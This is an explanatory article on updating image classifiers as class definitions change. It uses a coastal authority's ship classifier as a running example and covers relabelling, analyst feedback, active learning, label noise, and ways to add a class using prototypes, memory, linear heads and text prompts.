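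The table shows average accuracy per class in per cent. For Mapillary, where the model labels every pixel, it shows the average overlap between predicted and true regions. The last column is for a model trained with new labels on all the images, which requires twice as much labelling.

| Dataset and labels bought | Relabel old images | Label new images | Label new images, also use old ones | New labels on everything |
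|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 10,000 | 65.3 | 65.8 | 70.4 | 71.3 |
| iNaturalist, 50,000 | 71.3 | 73.6 | 84.3 | 84.5 |
| Mapillary, 2,500 | 29.1 | 30.4 | 31.4 | 31.7 |
| Mapillary, 9,000 | 35.0 | 34.1 | 35.7 | 36.2 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that labelling new data is "a far better strategy", but the second and third columns alone don't support such strong wording. The differences are small, and relabelling did better in the larger Mapillary test, although that test had only one run per method. The clear advantage comes from labelling new images while still training on the old ones with their broad labels, which doubles the number of training images.

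The comparison also assumes that new images cost nothing to collect and that relabelling an old image costs as much as labelling a new one. The first assumption suits the coastal authority, which gets 1,000 new ship images a day. The second may not, since an analyst who already knows that a picture shows a ferry only has to decide which kind. Lin and colleagues reply that dataset curators usually relabel from scratch, partly to avoid carrying over old mistakes.

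Keeping the encoder frozen worked badly in these tests. On iNaturalist, training only a new head on the new labels gave 50.8% accuracy, compared with 73.6% for adjusting the whole network. The encoder had learned to distinguish orders of animals and plants, and may have discarded details that separate species. A general-purpose encoder trained on far more varied images might keep more of those details, but these experiments didn't include one.

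### How old labels become wrong

An old "ferry" label is still true after the split, but it is less specific. The label becomes wrong for car ferries if the engineers add a "car ferry" class and keep the old "ferry" class for passenger ferries. Suppose the archive contains 2,000 ferry images, 800 of which show car ferries, and analysts add 100 new images labeled "car ferry". The training set then has 900 images of car ferries, 800 of them with the wrong label. If the old and new images look alike, a model that fits this data well will give a typical car ferry only an 11% probability of being a car ferry.

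Lin and colleagues avoid this by treating an old label as partial information. For an old ferry image, the training loss becomes

−log(p(car ferry) + p(passenger ferry)),

which rewards the model for choosing either kind of ferry without saying which is right. They also let the model guess the narrower class of each old image, then use the old label to correct the guess. If the model gives 30% to car ferry, 40% to passenger ferry and 30% to tug, they remove the tug and rescale the other two to 43% and 57%. Engineers can do this only if they know which definition each label followed, so it helps to store that with the label.

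Real redefinitions are messier than a clean split. Mapillary's second version added a "special subject" class that includes some objects from the old "child" and "police officer" classes. It also divided the old catch-all background class into nine new ones, including traffic cones, so a model trained on the first version had learned to treat cones as background. Treating old labels as partial information did no better on Mapillary than simpler joint training, in which the old and new classes share an encoder but have separate heads. *CLEO*, which treats changing class definitions as a continual-learning problem, finds that existing methods for adding classes have shortcomings when class definitions change and proposes a new method.

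Definitions can also change without anyone deciding to change them. ImageNet's classes came from definitions in WordNet, a dictionary-like database, but *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) reports that these definitions were often lost during data collection and labelling. For its new labels, annotators looked at the pictures in each class and then wrote a working definition to match. They preferred changing a class name to discarding pictures. This makes the labels consistent with the images, but an operator has to check that the new definition is still the one users need.

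Old definitions affect tests as well as training. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) describes models that answer "Reptilia" for a snake, the class given in older textbooks, and are marked wrong because the reference taxonomy now splits that class into four. The difference between lenient and strict scoring was 0.10 for reptiles, three times as large as for the next group. A low score can therefore reflect a changed definition instead of poor recognition. The authority would have the reverse problem, because its old test images are labeled only "ferry" and can't be used to measure whether the new model distinguishes car ferries from passenger ferries. Analysts would have to relabel those ferries first.

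## Turning analysts' corrections into training data

Adding a class, splitting one or measuring a drop in accuracy requires labels from people, and the analysts who already check the classifier's answers are well placed to provide them. The quickest correction is clicking "wrong". Analysts can also name the right class, draw a box, point out an object the detector missed, or write a rule. Slower feedback usually carries more information.

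### What each kind of feedback costs

| Feedback | What a model can learn from it | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming an answer | This image belongs to the class given | 1 to 4 seconds |
| Rejecting an answer | This image does not belong to the class given | 1 to 4 seconds |
| Naming the right class | Which class this image belongs to | 2 to 3 seconds |
| Drawing a box | Where the object is and how large it is | 6 to 42 seconds |
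| Pointing out a missed object | The detector treated an object as background | 3 to 8 seconds to search, plus the box |
| Writing a rule | How to treat a whole group of images | Varies with the rule |

The shortest times come from *A Taught-Obesrve-Ask (TOA) Method for Object Detection with Critical Supervision* (2017), which allows 1.6 seconds for a yes-or-no answer, 2.4 for typing a class name and 2.6 for scanning an image for missed objects. For boxes, *An Adaptive Supervision Framework for Active Learning in Object Detection* (2019) cites ImageNet medians of 25.5 seconds to draw a box, 9.0 to verify it and 7.8 to check for more objects of the same class.

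Better tools have cut the time it takes to draw a box. In extreme clicking, the annotator clicks on an object's four outermost points instead of dragging a rectangle around it. *Efficient Object Annotation via Speaking and Pointing* (2019) gives an average of 7.4 seconds per box for this method. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports averages of 6.3 to 11.6 seconds, though these include existing boxes that annotators only had to accept or adjust. Medians can also understate the time needed. *Extreme clicking for efficient object annotation* (2017) reports that producing a good box the older way takes 34.5 seconds based on medians but 117 seconds based on averages, so a minority of difficult objects must take much of the time.

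In video, software can follow an object from frame to frame. *Rapid Object Annotation* (2024) reports that annotating six videos took three and a half hours with extreme clicking and 51 minutes with automatic tracking. *ClickBAIT-v2* (2018) had already combined a single click with tracking to train a detector while it was in use. The resulting boxes take little work to produce, but many show nearly the same picture, like the frames that Maven's "train AI" button collected.

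If the right class is missing from the list, rejecting a label without naming the right one can train the model to make a new error. Suppose the analyst rejects "ferry" for the service vessel in the first worked example and gives no other label. If the software removes ferry and rescales the remaining four probabilities, tug rises from 28% to just over half. Training on that result would make the model more likely to classify service vessels as tugs. The analyst can avoid this by naming the class, which takes about a second longer.

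A written rule can cover cases that no single label settles. *CALICO* (2026) describes a system in which a model drafts labels and experts comment on them in ordinary language. The software condenses the comments into reusable rules, shows the user the proposed change to the model's instructions, and saves it only if the user approves. The ship classifier doesn't take written instructions, but its labellers can follow a rule such as "a boat with a padded bow for boarding turbines is a service vessel, even if it looks like a tug", which would keep their labels consistent.

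### Choosing which images to label

At 1.6 seconds per ship, an analyst could check all of the day's 1,000 ships in under half an hour. But most of these timings are for everyday objects that anyone can recognise. To tell a service vessel from a tug, the analyst may have to look up the ship in a register or wait for a better image, so the authority still has to decide which ships are worth checking.

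In active learning, software makes that choice. Its most common form, uncertainty sampling, selects the images on which the model is least sure. One measure of this is the margin between the two most probable classes:

margin = p₁ − p₂.

In the worked example, the classifier gave the service vessel 46% for ferry and 28% for tug, a margin of 0.18. The clear picture of a cargo ship had a margin of about 0.86, so the software would send the service vessel to the analyst first.

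However, if the classifier mislabels a service vessel as "tug" with 97% confidence, the margin is at least 0.94, so uncertainty sampling would rank the image near the bottom of the list even though its label would be among the most useful. An analyst browsing the day's images might notice the error immediately. People who choose their own examples can find confident errors like this, but they may also keep choosing the same striking examples.

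*The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025) proposes weighing the benefit of a label against its cost:

label image x if (expected gain in performance from x) / (cost of labelling x) > τ,

where τ is a threshold the operator chooses. An unusual aircraft might justify an expert's time, while a well-lit airliner of a familiar type would not. The rule is sensible, but nobody knows the gain before labelling the image. The proposal estimates it from signs such as the model's uncertainty and its past errors on similar images, so it can share the blind spot of uncertainty sampling.

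### The user's own definition

In *Agile Modeling* (2023), Stretcu, Vendrow and colleagues at Google asked 14 volunteers to build image classifiers without doing any engineering. Each volunteer had one concept, and the concepts ranged from fairly objective, such as pie charts, to subjective, such as gourmet tuna.

The volunteer described the concept in a few phrases and could add phrases for what it excluded, such as "canned tuna". The software searched a large web collection for images whose embeddings were close to those of the phrases, and the volunteer rated 100 of them as positive or negative. The software then trained a small classifier on the images' existing embeddings and used uncertainty sampling to choose another 100 images for the volunteer to rate, repeating this for five rounds. Rating 100 images took 2 minutes and 49 seconds on average, choosing the next ones from ten million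 took 59 seconds, and training took 23 seconds. The whole process, with 600 ratings, took 24 minutes.

Stretcu and colleagues compared the volunteers' classifiers with zero-shot classifiers, which use only the concept's name and no labelled images. They report that the volunteers' classifiers were at least 3% better after five minutes of the user's time and 16% better after 24 minutes. They measured this by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a classifier finds more of the right images and adds fewer wrong ones. The five-minute result depends on the encoder. With ALIGN, a vision-language model similar to CLIP, 100 ratings were enough to beat the zero-shot classifier, but with CLIP the first 100 ratings gave a worse classifier, and the volunteers needed a second round. By the study's timings, that round ends after more than seven minutes, including computing time.

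The study also tested whether crowd workers could do the labelling, using instructions from the volunteers that included notes on difficult cases. For the seven concepts on which the zero-shot classifier did worst, 600 ratings by the volunteer produced a better classifier than 3,000 ratings by crowd workers.

This comparison favours the volunteers, because each of them also labelled the images used to test their concept. The crowd could score lower only because they had a different idea of gourmet tuna. But the test is fair if the aim is to reproduce one user's definition. The coastal authority similarly decides whether a converted fishing boat that carries technicians counts as a service vessel. Its own analysts should label such cases, or at least write the rule for labelling them.

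### Letting people choose the examples

In *Human-Machine Collaboration for Fast Land Cover Mapping* (2020), Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues let labellers watch a model change as they worked. The model sorted each pixel of an aerial image into water, forest, field or hard surfaces such as roads. It was trained on images of Maryland, and the labellers had to adapt it to four areas of New York State.

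The team first compared automatic ways of choosing 400 pixels to label. The table shows the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over the classes, after the team adjusted the network's last two layers.

| How the software chose the points | Accuracy (%) | Overlap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No new points | 72.5 | 51.0 |
| At random | 82.5 | 67.7 |
| Smallest margin | 83.4 | 70.1 |
| Highest entropy | 73.1 | 58.7 |
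| At random among the model's mistakes | 78.1 | 63.1 |

Uncertainty sampling was only slightly better than random choice when it used margin, and far worse when it used entropy. The two measures agree when there are two classes, as in Agile Modeling, but not when there are four. Margin sampling favours pixels split almost evenly between two likely classes, such as field and forest, while entropy sampling favours pixels whose probability is spread across all four. Some of the latter may be too unusual to help the model classify other pixels.

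The last row shows that training only on the model's mistakes did worse than training on random points, even with perfect knowledge of where the model was wrong. This is probably because the mistakes don't represent each class accurately. Among ships the classifier calls ferries, the corrections include only those that aren't ferries. A model trained only on corrections would learn that ships resembling ferries are usually something else. The authority should therefore keep the answers its analysts confirm as well as the ones they correct.

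Robinson and colleagues then recruited 50 crowd workers. In each 15-minute task, a worker could click anywhere on the map to see the model's predictions, correct pixels, and press a button to retrain the model almost instantly. For comparison, the team simulated a worker who labelled random points at three seconds each, or about 300 per task. Within three minutes, the models trained on points chosen by people outperformed those trained on random points.

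In that result, the average for people covers only the top half of the workers. The team could partly predict who would do well, since 17 of the 25 best workers in the second task were also among the 25 best in the third, compared with the 12 or 13 expected by chance. An authority could give this job to its most skilled analysts, but it shouldn't expect the same benefit from everyone. The experiment compared people only with random choice, so it doesn't show whether they choose better than margin sampling.

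The best worker reached 89.1% accuracy after one hour across the four areas. Robinson and colleagues estimate from this that such workers could map the whole Chesapeake Bay watershed for $18,500, compared with $1.3 million for the existing map. The estimate assumes a workforce as good as the best of 50 people, and the existing map is probably somewhat more accurate, at 90% to 95%.

*Explainable Human-in-the-Loop Segmentation via Critic Feedback Signals* (2025) recruited 12 participants, half of them with backgrounds in environmental monitoring. Each corrected 20 images, using either standard tools or an interface designed to explain the model's failures and propagate corrections. Participants said the new interface reduced repetitive work. This evidence is encouraging but weak because the study was so small, and propagating corrections can also spread users' mistakes.

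### Examples from an operator's normal work

Some operators can't stop to label images. A soldier answering questions from the software, for example, may miss something dangerous. The software can instead treat actions the operator takes anyway, such as placing a marker on a map, as signs that an image contains something worth labelling.

Researchers tested this in a simulated mission with ten participants. The participants marked the video frames in which targets of three classes first appeared and, in a short review afterwards, marked where the targets were. The researchers then used the marked frames to teach a new class to a detector they had trained on only one.

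Retraining on as few as eight images gave an AP50 of 85.6 out of 100 on unseen images of the new class. AP50 combines the share of targets found with the share of boxes that are right, counting a box as right if it overlaps the true one by at least half. Average recall, which usually requires tighter boxes, was 42.5, so the detector located targets much better than it outlined them. After ten minutes of retraining, AP50 was 58.3 and average recall was 27.5, so the better result presumably took longer.

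The researchers also enlarged the training set 192-fold by randomly covering parts of the images, which made the detector better at finding small and partly hidden targets. Eight images become 1,536, but they still show only eight views of the new class. Targets and backgrounds are probably less varied in a simulated mission than in the field, so eight service vessels may not be enough for the coastal authority.

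But its staff leave similar traces. When a duty officer radios an unfamiliar boat or marks it on a chart, the software could save the image for an analyst to label at the end of the shift.

### Searching for rare examples

Ecologists have used agile modelling in practice to classify sound recordings. *The Search for Squawk* (Dumoulin, Stretcu and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers for fish sounds on Indonesian coral reefs, birds on Christmas Island, and adult and young honeycreepers in Hawaii. The ecologist supplies one example of a sound, and the software finds the recordings with the most similar embeddings. The ecologist marks which ones contain the sound, and the software trains a classifier on these labels.

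Volunteers took just over four hours to find 137 songs of a common Hawaiian bird in seven hours of recordings. Reviewing the 500 clips most similar to a single example took less than 20 minutes and produced 472 clips with the song, cutting the time per example from 109 seconds to 2.5. The coastal authority could search its archive the same way with a picture of one service vessel. Two days of traffic contain about 20 service vessels, but the search will find them only if the encoder gives them similar embeddings.

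The reef and Christmas Island teams alternated between labelling and retraining. Each of the ten classifiers with published timings took 20 to 43 minutes of an expert's time, including the final checks, and had an estimated AUROC of at least 0.955. The Hawaiian team instead collected a fixed number of examples by search and trained once. Its classifiers took 1.6 to 4.2 hours, with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.98. The lowest scores were for a bird that sounds like other honeycreepers, so these figures don't prove that alternating is better.

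In simulations, Dumoulin and colleagues compared four ways of choosing which clips to show an expert. For the rarest sounds, the highest-scoring clips often worked best, because uncertainty sampling found too few real examples. For more common sounds, clips from across the range of scores were more useful. A mixture of the ten highest-scoring clips and a spread of others did well in both cases, so it seems a good starting point for a class as rare as the service vessels.

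The classifier's errors also provided examples of new classes. The team had almost no recordings of the Christmas Island emerald dove, and found some of its first examples while checking false detections of another pigeon species. Similarly, the ships that analysts remove from the "ferry" class may include the first examples of service vessels.

### Errors that analysts never see

Analysts can correct only what the software shows them. Suppose a detector draws boxes around 900 of a day's 1,000 ships and around 60 patches of waves. If analysts confirm the 900 and reject the 60, their records will show that 94% of the boxes were right but won't include the 100 missed ships. If engineers then treat everything outside the confirmed boxes as background, they will make the problem worse by training the detector to ignore those ships.

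Feedback on flagged images can still help control false alarms. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) cites work by Vishwakarma and colleagues that uses such feedback to adjust a detection threshold while guaranteeing a limit on the false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rate does not measure how many objects the detector misses.

The bioacoustics teams dealt with this by checking low-scoring clips too. They sorted all clips by score into groups, such as the bottom 50%, the next 25% and the next 12.5%, and checked some from each. The estimated share of clips with the sound is

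P(sound) = Σ P(sound | group) × P(group).

Suppose the authority sorts the 10,000 ships from ten days of traffic by their score for "service vessel" and splits them into groups of 5,000, 2,500, 1,250 and 1,250, from lowest scores to highest. An analyst checks 100 ships in each group and finds none, none, one and seven service vessels. Scaling these counts up to the full groups gives an estimated total of 12.5 + 87.5 = 100. An analyst who checked only the top group would have missed about one in eight service vessels. The estimate is rough because finding none among 100 ships is still plausible if 3% of the group are service vessels, and 3% of the largest group is 150 ships. Dumoulin and colleagues therefore calculate a range of plausible totals.

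This check covers only ships the detector found. To find the ships it missed, someone has to look at complete scenes, including those with no detections.

### Accepted errors and lost trust

An analyst who trusts the software may accept wrong answers without checking them, a habit known as automation bias. Suppose the classifier is wrong about 20 of 100 ships and the analyst notices 14 of the errors. The other six enter the training data as confirmed labels, and the classifier's measured accuracy is 86% instead of 80%. The authority can find out how often this happens by hiding the classifier's answers for a random sample of ships, then comparing them with the analyst's labels.

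Correcting many errors may reduce trust. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, showed 107 people the output of a supposed face detector whose accuracy was fixed at 80% for all three rounds. Some participants only marked each output as right or wrong, while others also had to delete and redraw boxes. Those who redrew boxes judged the detector's change over the session more negatively, although it hadn't changed. Whether participants believed the detector was learning from them made no significant difference.

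The experiment found no significant effect of giving feedback on trust and only a borderline effect on estimated accuracy, so it doesn't firmly support the abstract's stronger claim that feedback lowered both in this kind of task. The safer lesson is that analysts' impressions are a poor measure of whether an update has improved the classifier. In a similar experiment with texts, participants thought the system was improving when it wasn't.

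### Disagreement and wrong labels

Careful people also disagree. To test their land-cover models, Robinson and colleagues collected 6,009 crowd labels, which yielded 3,441 unambiguous points. The labels at these points agreed with the official map 91.1% of the time. The map has errors too, so crowd mistakes can't explain all of the remaining 8.9%.

Having several analysts label the same object can reduce random mistakes. If three analysts are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right 97% of the time. But a vote doesn't help if all three mistake service vessels for tugs. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* reports that 11 votes on one object take 16.5 to 21.1 seconds in total. The votes can also be turned into a soft label, which preserves the disagreement for training. For example, a seven-to-four split becomes 64% tug and 36% service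 vessel.

Checking every label several times is expensive, so engineers look for the doubtful ones. *Deep Active Learning with Noisy Oracle in Object Detection* (2023) splits the labelling budget between new images and a review of labels that may be wrong. Engineers can choose labels for review by their loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the recorded label. A label with a probability of 0.90 has a loss of 0.11, while one with 0.02 has a loss of 3.9. This method can flag correct labels for a new class, because a model that has barely learned to recognise service vessels gives even their correct labels a high loss. Reviewers should expect many such labels and avoid deleting them automatically.

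Other methods correct the training set without a reviewer. In *Self-Updating Models with Error Remediation*, Doak, Smith and Ingram tested one called rank pruning at Sandia National Laboratories on small satellite images with and without ships. They reversed 20% of the labels in the initial training data. Rank pruning estimates how often each label is wrong, removes a matching number of the least plausible examples, and reweights the rest. The model then continued to train on its own predictions for new images. Rank pruning brought it closer to a model trained on correct labels.

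The test was easier than real use. Doak and colleagues left out 2,000 difficult images, which showed either parts of ships or objects that models often mistake for ships. They also chose at random which labels to reverse, whereas analysts tend to confuse types that look alike.

Doak and colleagues themselves identify a more serious weakness, which they call model coupling. When a model's own predictions serve as labels, its errors depend on how the images look. A correction method that relies on the same features can make the same errors and fail to detect the wrong labels. Automation bias can cause the same problem, because the wrong labels that analysts accept are also the model's predictions. They suggest using a separate correction model or a different view of the data. For ships, the second view could be the identity signals that many vessels broadcast by radio.

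Even accurate labels can harm a model if too many of them show the same few cases, because the model may fit those cases too closely. An adversary who can influence the corrections can also corrupt the model with deliberately false labels, and methods designed for random mistakes may miss labels chosen to look plausible. The authority can limit the damage by recording who made each correction and having a second person review unusual ones before training. If an account later proves untrustworthy, engineers can remove its corrections and retrain the model from an earlier version.

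## Adding a class without retraining the network

Once analysts have labelled some service vessels, the coastal authority can often add the class without changing the encoder, which turns each picture into an embedding. Engineers change only the step that turns embeddings into names, and they have four main ways to do this.

| Method | What the system stores | Adding an example | Withdrawing an example | Time needed |
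|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | An average embedding and a count for each class | Move the average slightly | Move it back | Well under a second |
| Labelled memory | Every labelled embedding | Add an entry | Delete the entry | Well under a second |
| Linear head | A set of weights for each class, plus embeddings for refitting | Refit the head | Refit without the example | Seconds to about a minute |
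| Text prompt | The embedding of a phrase for each class | Impossible, except by rewording the phrase | Restore the old phrase | Well under a second |

The times do not include labelling. All four methods keep or can restore what the system stores about the old classes, but none guarantees that the classifier will still give ships from those classes the same labels.

### Prototypes

A prototype classifier gives each image the name of the class with the nearest average embedding. Suppose the average μ comes from n examples, and an analyst labels another one with embedding z. The new average is

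μ_new = μ + (z − μ)/(n + 1).

The system needs only the old average and the count for this. To withdraw an example from an average of n, it computes

μ_new = μ − (z − μ)/(n − 1),

so it has to keep z, or the picture it came from. Imagine an embedding of just two numbers, with four service vessels averaging (4, 2). A fifth at (5, 2.5) moves the prototype to (4.2, 2.1), and withdrawing it moves the prototype back to (4, 2).

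Adding a sixth prototype changes neither the network's weights nor the other five prototypes, but it can still cause errors. Suppose the tug prototype is at (2, 2), the ferry prototype is at (7, 7) and the other three are further away. A tug at (3.2, 2.4) is 1.26 from the tug prototype and 5.97 from the ferry prototype, so the classifier labels it correctly. Then the authority adds a prototype for service vessels at (4, 2). The same tug is only 0.89 from the new prototype, so the classifier now labels it a service vessel.

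The border between the two classes runs halfway between their prototypes, where the first number is 3. If tugs scatter around their prototype in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, 16% of them fall on the service vessels' side of the border. If service vessels scatter just as widely, then on a day with 100 tugs and ten service vessels, the updated classifier labels about eight service vessels correctly and mislabels about 16 tugs as service vessels.

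Part of the trouble is that the nearest-prototype rule treats all classes as equally common. With ten tugs for every service vessel, a ship whose first number is x is more likely to be a service vessel only if

2x − 6 > ln 10,

which puts the border at about 4.15. The classifier then misnames one or two tugs a day, but it recognises only about four of the ten service vessels. The authority can choose a border in between according to the cost of each error. It can't avoid both kinds of error, because the two groups overlap.

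A prototype made from a single example is risky. If the first service vessel an analyst labels is at (3, 2), the halfway border moves to 2.5 and 31% of tugs fall on the wrong side. The average of 20 examples typically misses the true centre by about 0.22 in each direction.

### Correcting a classifier on a phone

*Continual Error Correction on Low-Resource Devices* (Paramonov, Tsalikidis and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that phone users can correct themselves. It starts with three prototypes per class. When a user corrects an answer, the phone stores the picture's embedding as another prototype of the right class. The correction therefore affects only images close to that picture, whereas adjusting a class average would shift every border of the class.

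Paramonov and colleagues tested the method on Food-101, a set of pictures of 101 dishes, where the uncorrected classifier was right 90.6% of the time. One labelled example per class corrected 51.1% of its errors, and ten corrected 91.0%. With one example per class, the classifier misnamed only 0.018% of the pictures it had named correctly before any correction. That is very little forgetting, but they did not measure whether later corrections undo earlier ones. They also did not add a class.

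They also don't say whether they removed the labelled pictures from the test, which could greatly inflate the results. They tested on 150 of Food-101's 1,000 pictures per class, and the classifier got about 14 of those wrong. If the labelled pictures came from these errors and stayed in the test, each would match its own stored copy. Ten per class would then account for about 70 of the 91 percentage points. One per class would account for only about seven of the 51, so the single-example result is more believable.

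The share of errors that one example per class corrected depended heavily on the encoder. The team had fine-tuned a large encoder, DINOv2, on food pictures and then trained a phone-sized one to imitate it. When they trained the small encoder on food pictures without having it imitate the large one, one example per class corrected just 0.6% of errors. The fine-tuned large encoder had the highest initial accuracy, 92.4%, but one example per class corrected only 15.1% of its errors. An operator who picks the encoder with the best accuracy on today's classes may therefore get one that is hard to correct.

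Phones have limited storage, so the system deletes a prototype when it reaches its storage limit. Paramonov and colleagues suggest removing the one that has gone unused longest. This would be a poor rule for the coastal authority, because it would tend to delete prototypes of rare ships first.

### A memory of labelled embeddings

A memory keeps each labelled embedding as a separate entry. To classify a new image, the system finds the closest entries and takes a vote among their labels. How it counts the votes matters for a new class with few entries. Suppose the five entries closest to a ship are, in order, two service vessels and three tugs. A simple majority vote would label the ship a tug. *Towards flexible perception with visual memory* (Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues, 2024) instead gives the entry at rank r a weight of 1/(r + 2), so service vessel wins with 1/3 + 1/4 = 0.58 against 1/5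 + 1/6 + 1/7 = 0.51 for tug. On ImageNet, equal voting became less accurate as more neighbours were counted, while rank-weighted voting improved and then levelled off.

Geirhos and colleagues used a frozen DINOv2 encoder to fill a memory with the training images of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, then added labelled images of 64 other classes. Without further training, the system correctly classified about 87% of test images from the new classes. Its accuracy on ImageNet changed by no more than 0.04 percentage points.

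An average over 1,000 classes can hide a serious loss in the few that resemble a new one. ImageNet has 50 test images per class, so a drop of 0.04 points is 20 images out of 50,000. If all 20 were in one class, that class's accuracy would fall by 40 points. The team also took the 64 classes from a collection designed not to overlap with ImageNet, whereas the coastal authority is adding a ship that looks like a tug.

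A few examples can be enough to add a class. In another test, Geirhos and colleagues treated each of 10,000 animal and plant species in turn as newly discovered, with 50 images of every other species in memory. Accuracy on the new species rose substantially with the first five to ten images.

Deleting an entry removes its influence completely, unless the encoder was trained on that picture. The system can also show an analyst the stored pictures that led to an answer, which makes a wrong label easier to trace. Geirhos and colleagues counted how often each entry had contributed to a wrong answer on the training images and gave the worst ones less weight. This raised ImageNet accuracy from 83.6% to 84.1%.

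Adding a class this way takes storage and search time, though both can be small. *Memento* (Lee, Mei and colleagues, 2026) stores 50,000 embeddings of 128 numbers each on a memory card attached to a microcontroller. The device sorts them into 512 clusters, finds the cluster whose centre is closest to the new image, and searches only that cluster. A search takes about 43 milliseconds, most of it spent reading the card. Searching only one cluster can miss a close match just across its border.

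Memento is a system for sensors with slow radio links. When a camera trap takes a picture that resembles one it has already sent, it transmits only the number of the stored entry. Otherwise it sends the picture, and both ends of the link add it to their memory. Lee and colleagues tested Memento on a stream of wildlife pictures that switched abruptly to classes missing from the memory. The accuracy of a conventional classifier on the device fell to 0% because its list of classes included none of the new ones. Memento's accuracy dipped briefly, then settled at 83% to 87%.

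The figure of 83% to 87% includes answers from a large classifier in the cloud, which labelled each picture that had no close match in the memory. Engineers had fine-tuned this classifier on the same dataset, so it could already recognize the classes that were new to the camera, and it kept its accuracy after the switch. The coastal authority has no cloud model that can already recognize service vessels, so its analysts would have to label the pictures that have no close match.

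### A linear head

A linear head gives class k the score

sₖ = wₖ · z + bₖ,

where wₖ is a list of weights and bₖ a constant. A prototype classifier is a special case. If we expand the squared distance ‖z − μₖ‖² and drop ‖z‖², which is the same for every class, the nearest prototype turns out to be the one with the highest score for wₖ = μₖ and bₖ = −‖μₖ‖²/2. A fitted head differs in that its weights are chosen to separate the classes, not to describe their centres.

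To add service vessels, engineers add a sixth set of weights, w₆ and b₆. They can fit only this set and keep the other five fixed. A vessel previously classified as a tug may then be reclassified as a service vessel, but never as a ferry. They can also refit all six sets, which may give a better result but can move the boundary between any two classes.

Either way, they need embeddings of old ships as well as new ones. Suppose they trained w₆ on service vessels only. With a step size of η, each example would change it to

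w₆ + η(1 − p₆)z,

where p₆ is the current probability of "service vessel". Every step raises the score for pictures like z, including many tugs, and no step lowers it. Old embeddings prevent this, and they take up little room. Ten thousand of them, with 384 numbers each, fill about 15 megabytes.

Fitting takes seconds, as in the Agile Modeling experiments, because the encoder is already trained. Researchers who added objects to a recognition system one at a time found that unequal numbers of examples biased the scores, and corrected this by changing the weights. They also found that closely related classes make bad counterexamples. Treating pictures labelled "dress" as examples of "not a Barbie" made recognition worse, because the doll wears a dress.

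A fitted head is sometimes more accurate than the faster methods. With the same DINOv2 encoder, Geirhos and colleagues report 86.3% accuracy on ImageNet for a linear head and 83.5% for a memory. Paramonov and colleagues found almost no difference between a linear head and prototypes, with the head half a point ahead on Food-101 and 0.7 points behind on a flower dataset.

### Text prompts

Vision-language models can add a class before anyone has labelled a single picture. The operator types a phrase such as "crew transfer vessel", the model turns it into an embedding t, and the score for an image is the cosine similarity

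z · t / (‖z‖ ‖t‖).

Adding the new phrase takes one pass through the text encoder. As with prototypes, this leaves the other classes' scores unchanged, but the new class can outscore them. The result also depends on what the model associates with the phrase. "Service vessel" could describe many kinds of ship, and rewording it is a clumsy way to correct a particular mistake.

Refael, Aides and colleagues (2025), in *On-the-Fly OVD Adaptation with FLAME*, combine a phrase with a few labels. They start from an open-vocabulary detector, which draws boxes around whatever the user's phrase describes. FLAME then works in four steps:

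1. The detector collects many candidate boxes for the phrase, including a lot of wrong ones.
2. The software estimates which candidates lie near the border between right and wrong, groups them by similarity and picks one from each group.
3. The user marks these 30 or so examples as right or wrong.
4. The software trains a small classifier on their embeddings and uses it to filter all the candidates.

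The adaptation takes about a minute per class on an ordinary processor. Refael and colleagues justify the second step by proving that, for classifiers like theirs, only the examples at the border affect the result. But nobody knows exactly which examples those are before labelling the rest, so the software has to estimate which they are.

FLAME was tested on DOTA and DIOR, two collections of overhead images. The table shows average precision out of 100, the measure AP50 is based on.

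| Detector | DOTA | DIOR |
|---|---|---|
| General detector, phrase only | 13.8 | 15.0 |
| Detector fine-tuned on overhead images, phrase only | 31.8 | 29.4 |
| The same fine-tuned detector with FLAME, 30 labels per class | 54.0 | 53.2 |

Thirty labels added more than 20 points, but the detector had already learned from three million overhead images and another 67,000 with labelled objects. An operator who starts from a general detector shouldn't expect to reach 54.

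The average also hides some losses, since FLAME raised the score for 28 classes but lowered it for five. Scores for ships rose in both collections, while the score for planes in DOTA fell from 78 to 54. FLAME produced no result for three more classes because, according to Refael and colleagues, the phrase had found no candidates to label. That is puzzling for one of the three, DOTA's tennis courts, because the phrase alone scored 77 on them. The scores for single classes also average well above the totals in the table, so they show the direction of a change more reliably than its size.

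FLAME trains a separate yes-or-no classifier for each class, so adding a service-vessel class can't alter the tug classifier. However, both classifiers may accept the same ship, and the operator then needs a rule for choosing between the two classes.

### When two classes share an embedding

All four methods fail if the encoder can't tell two classes apart. Let f(x) be the embedding of image x, and let g be the rule that turns embeddings into names. If tug a and service vessel b have the same embedding, then

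f(a) = f(b), so g(f(a)) = g(f(b)),

and both ships get the same name. More examples, prototypes or phrases change only g, so they can't help.

The embeddings of two similar classes usually overlap without being identical, like those of the dogs and cats in the experiment by Li and colleagues. Refael and colleagues write that the embeddings of fishing boats and yachts are similar and often inseparable. They propose FLAME as a remedy, but its classifier uses the same model's embeddings, so it helps only when those embeddings are separable but a phrase fails to separate them.

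Researchers who detect explosive hazards from the air have looked for a way to tell in advance whether a network can be extended from N classes to N + 1 with its features locked. They compared several ways of transforming the features, measuring distance and assigning a class, and also proposed judging by eye whether the embeddings form clusters. Such visual methods usually draw the distances between all pairs of embeddings as a grid, sorted so that similar items are next to each other, and a well-separated class appears as a dark square. The experiments used public benchmark images instead of images of hazards, so they don't show how often a hazard detector can be extended this way.

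The coastal authority could make a simpler check with 20 labelled service vessels and 100 tugs. It would remove each service vessel from the memory in turn and see whether the closest remaining entry is also a service vessel. An encoder that can't distinguish the two types would produce only about three such matches out of 20. If the actual count is close to that, more labels won't help much, and the authority has to retrain the encoder or use other information, such as the ships' radio signals.

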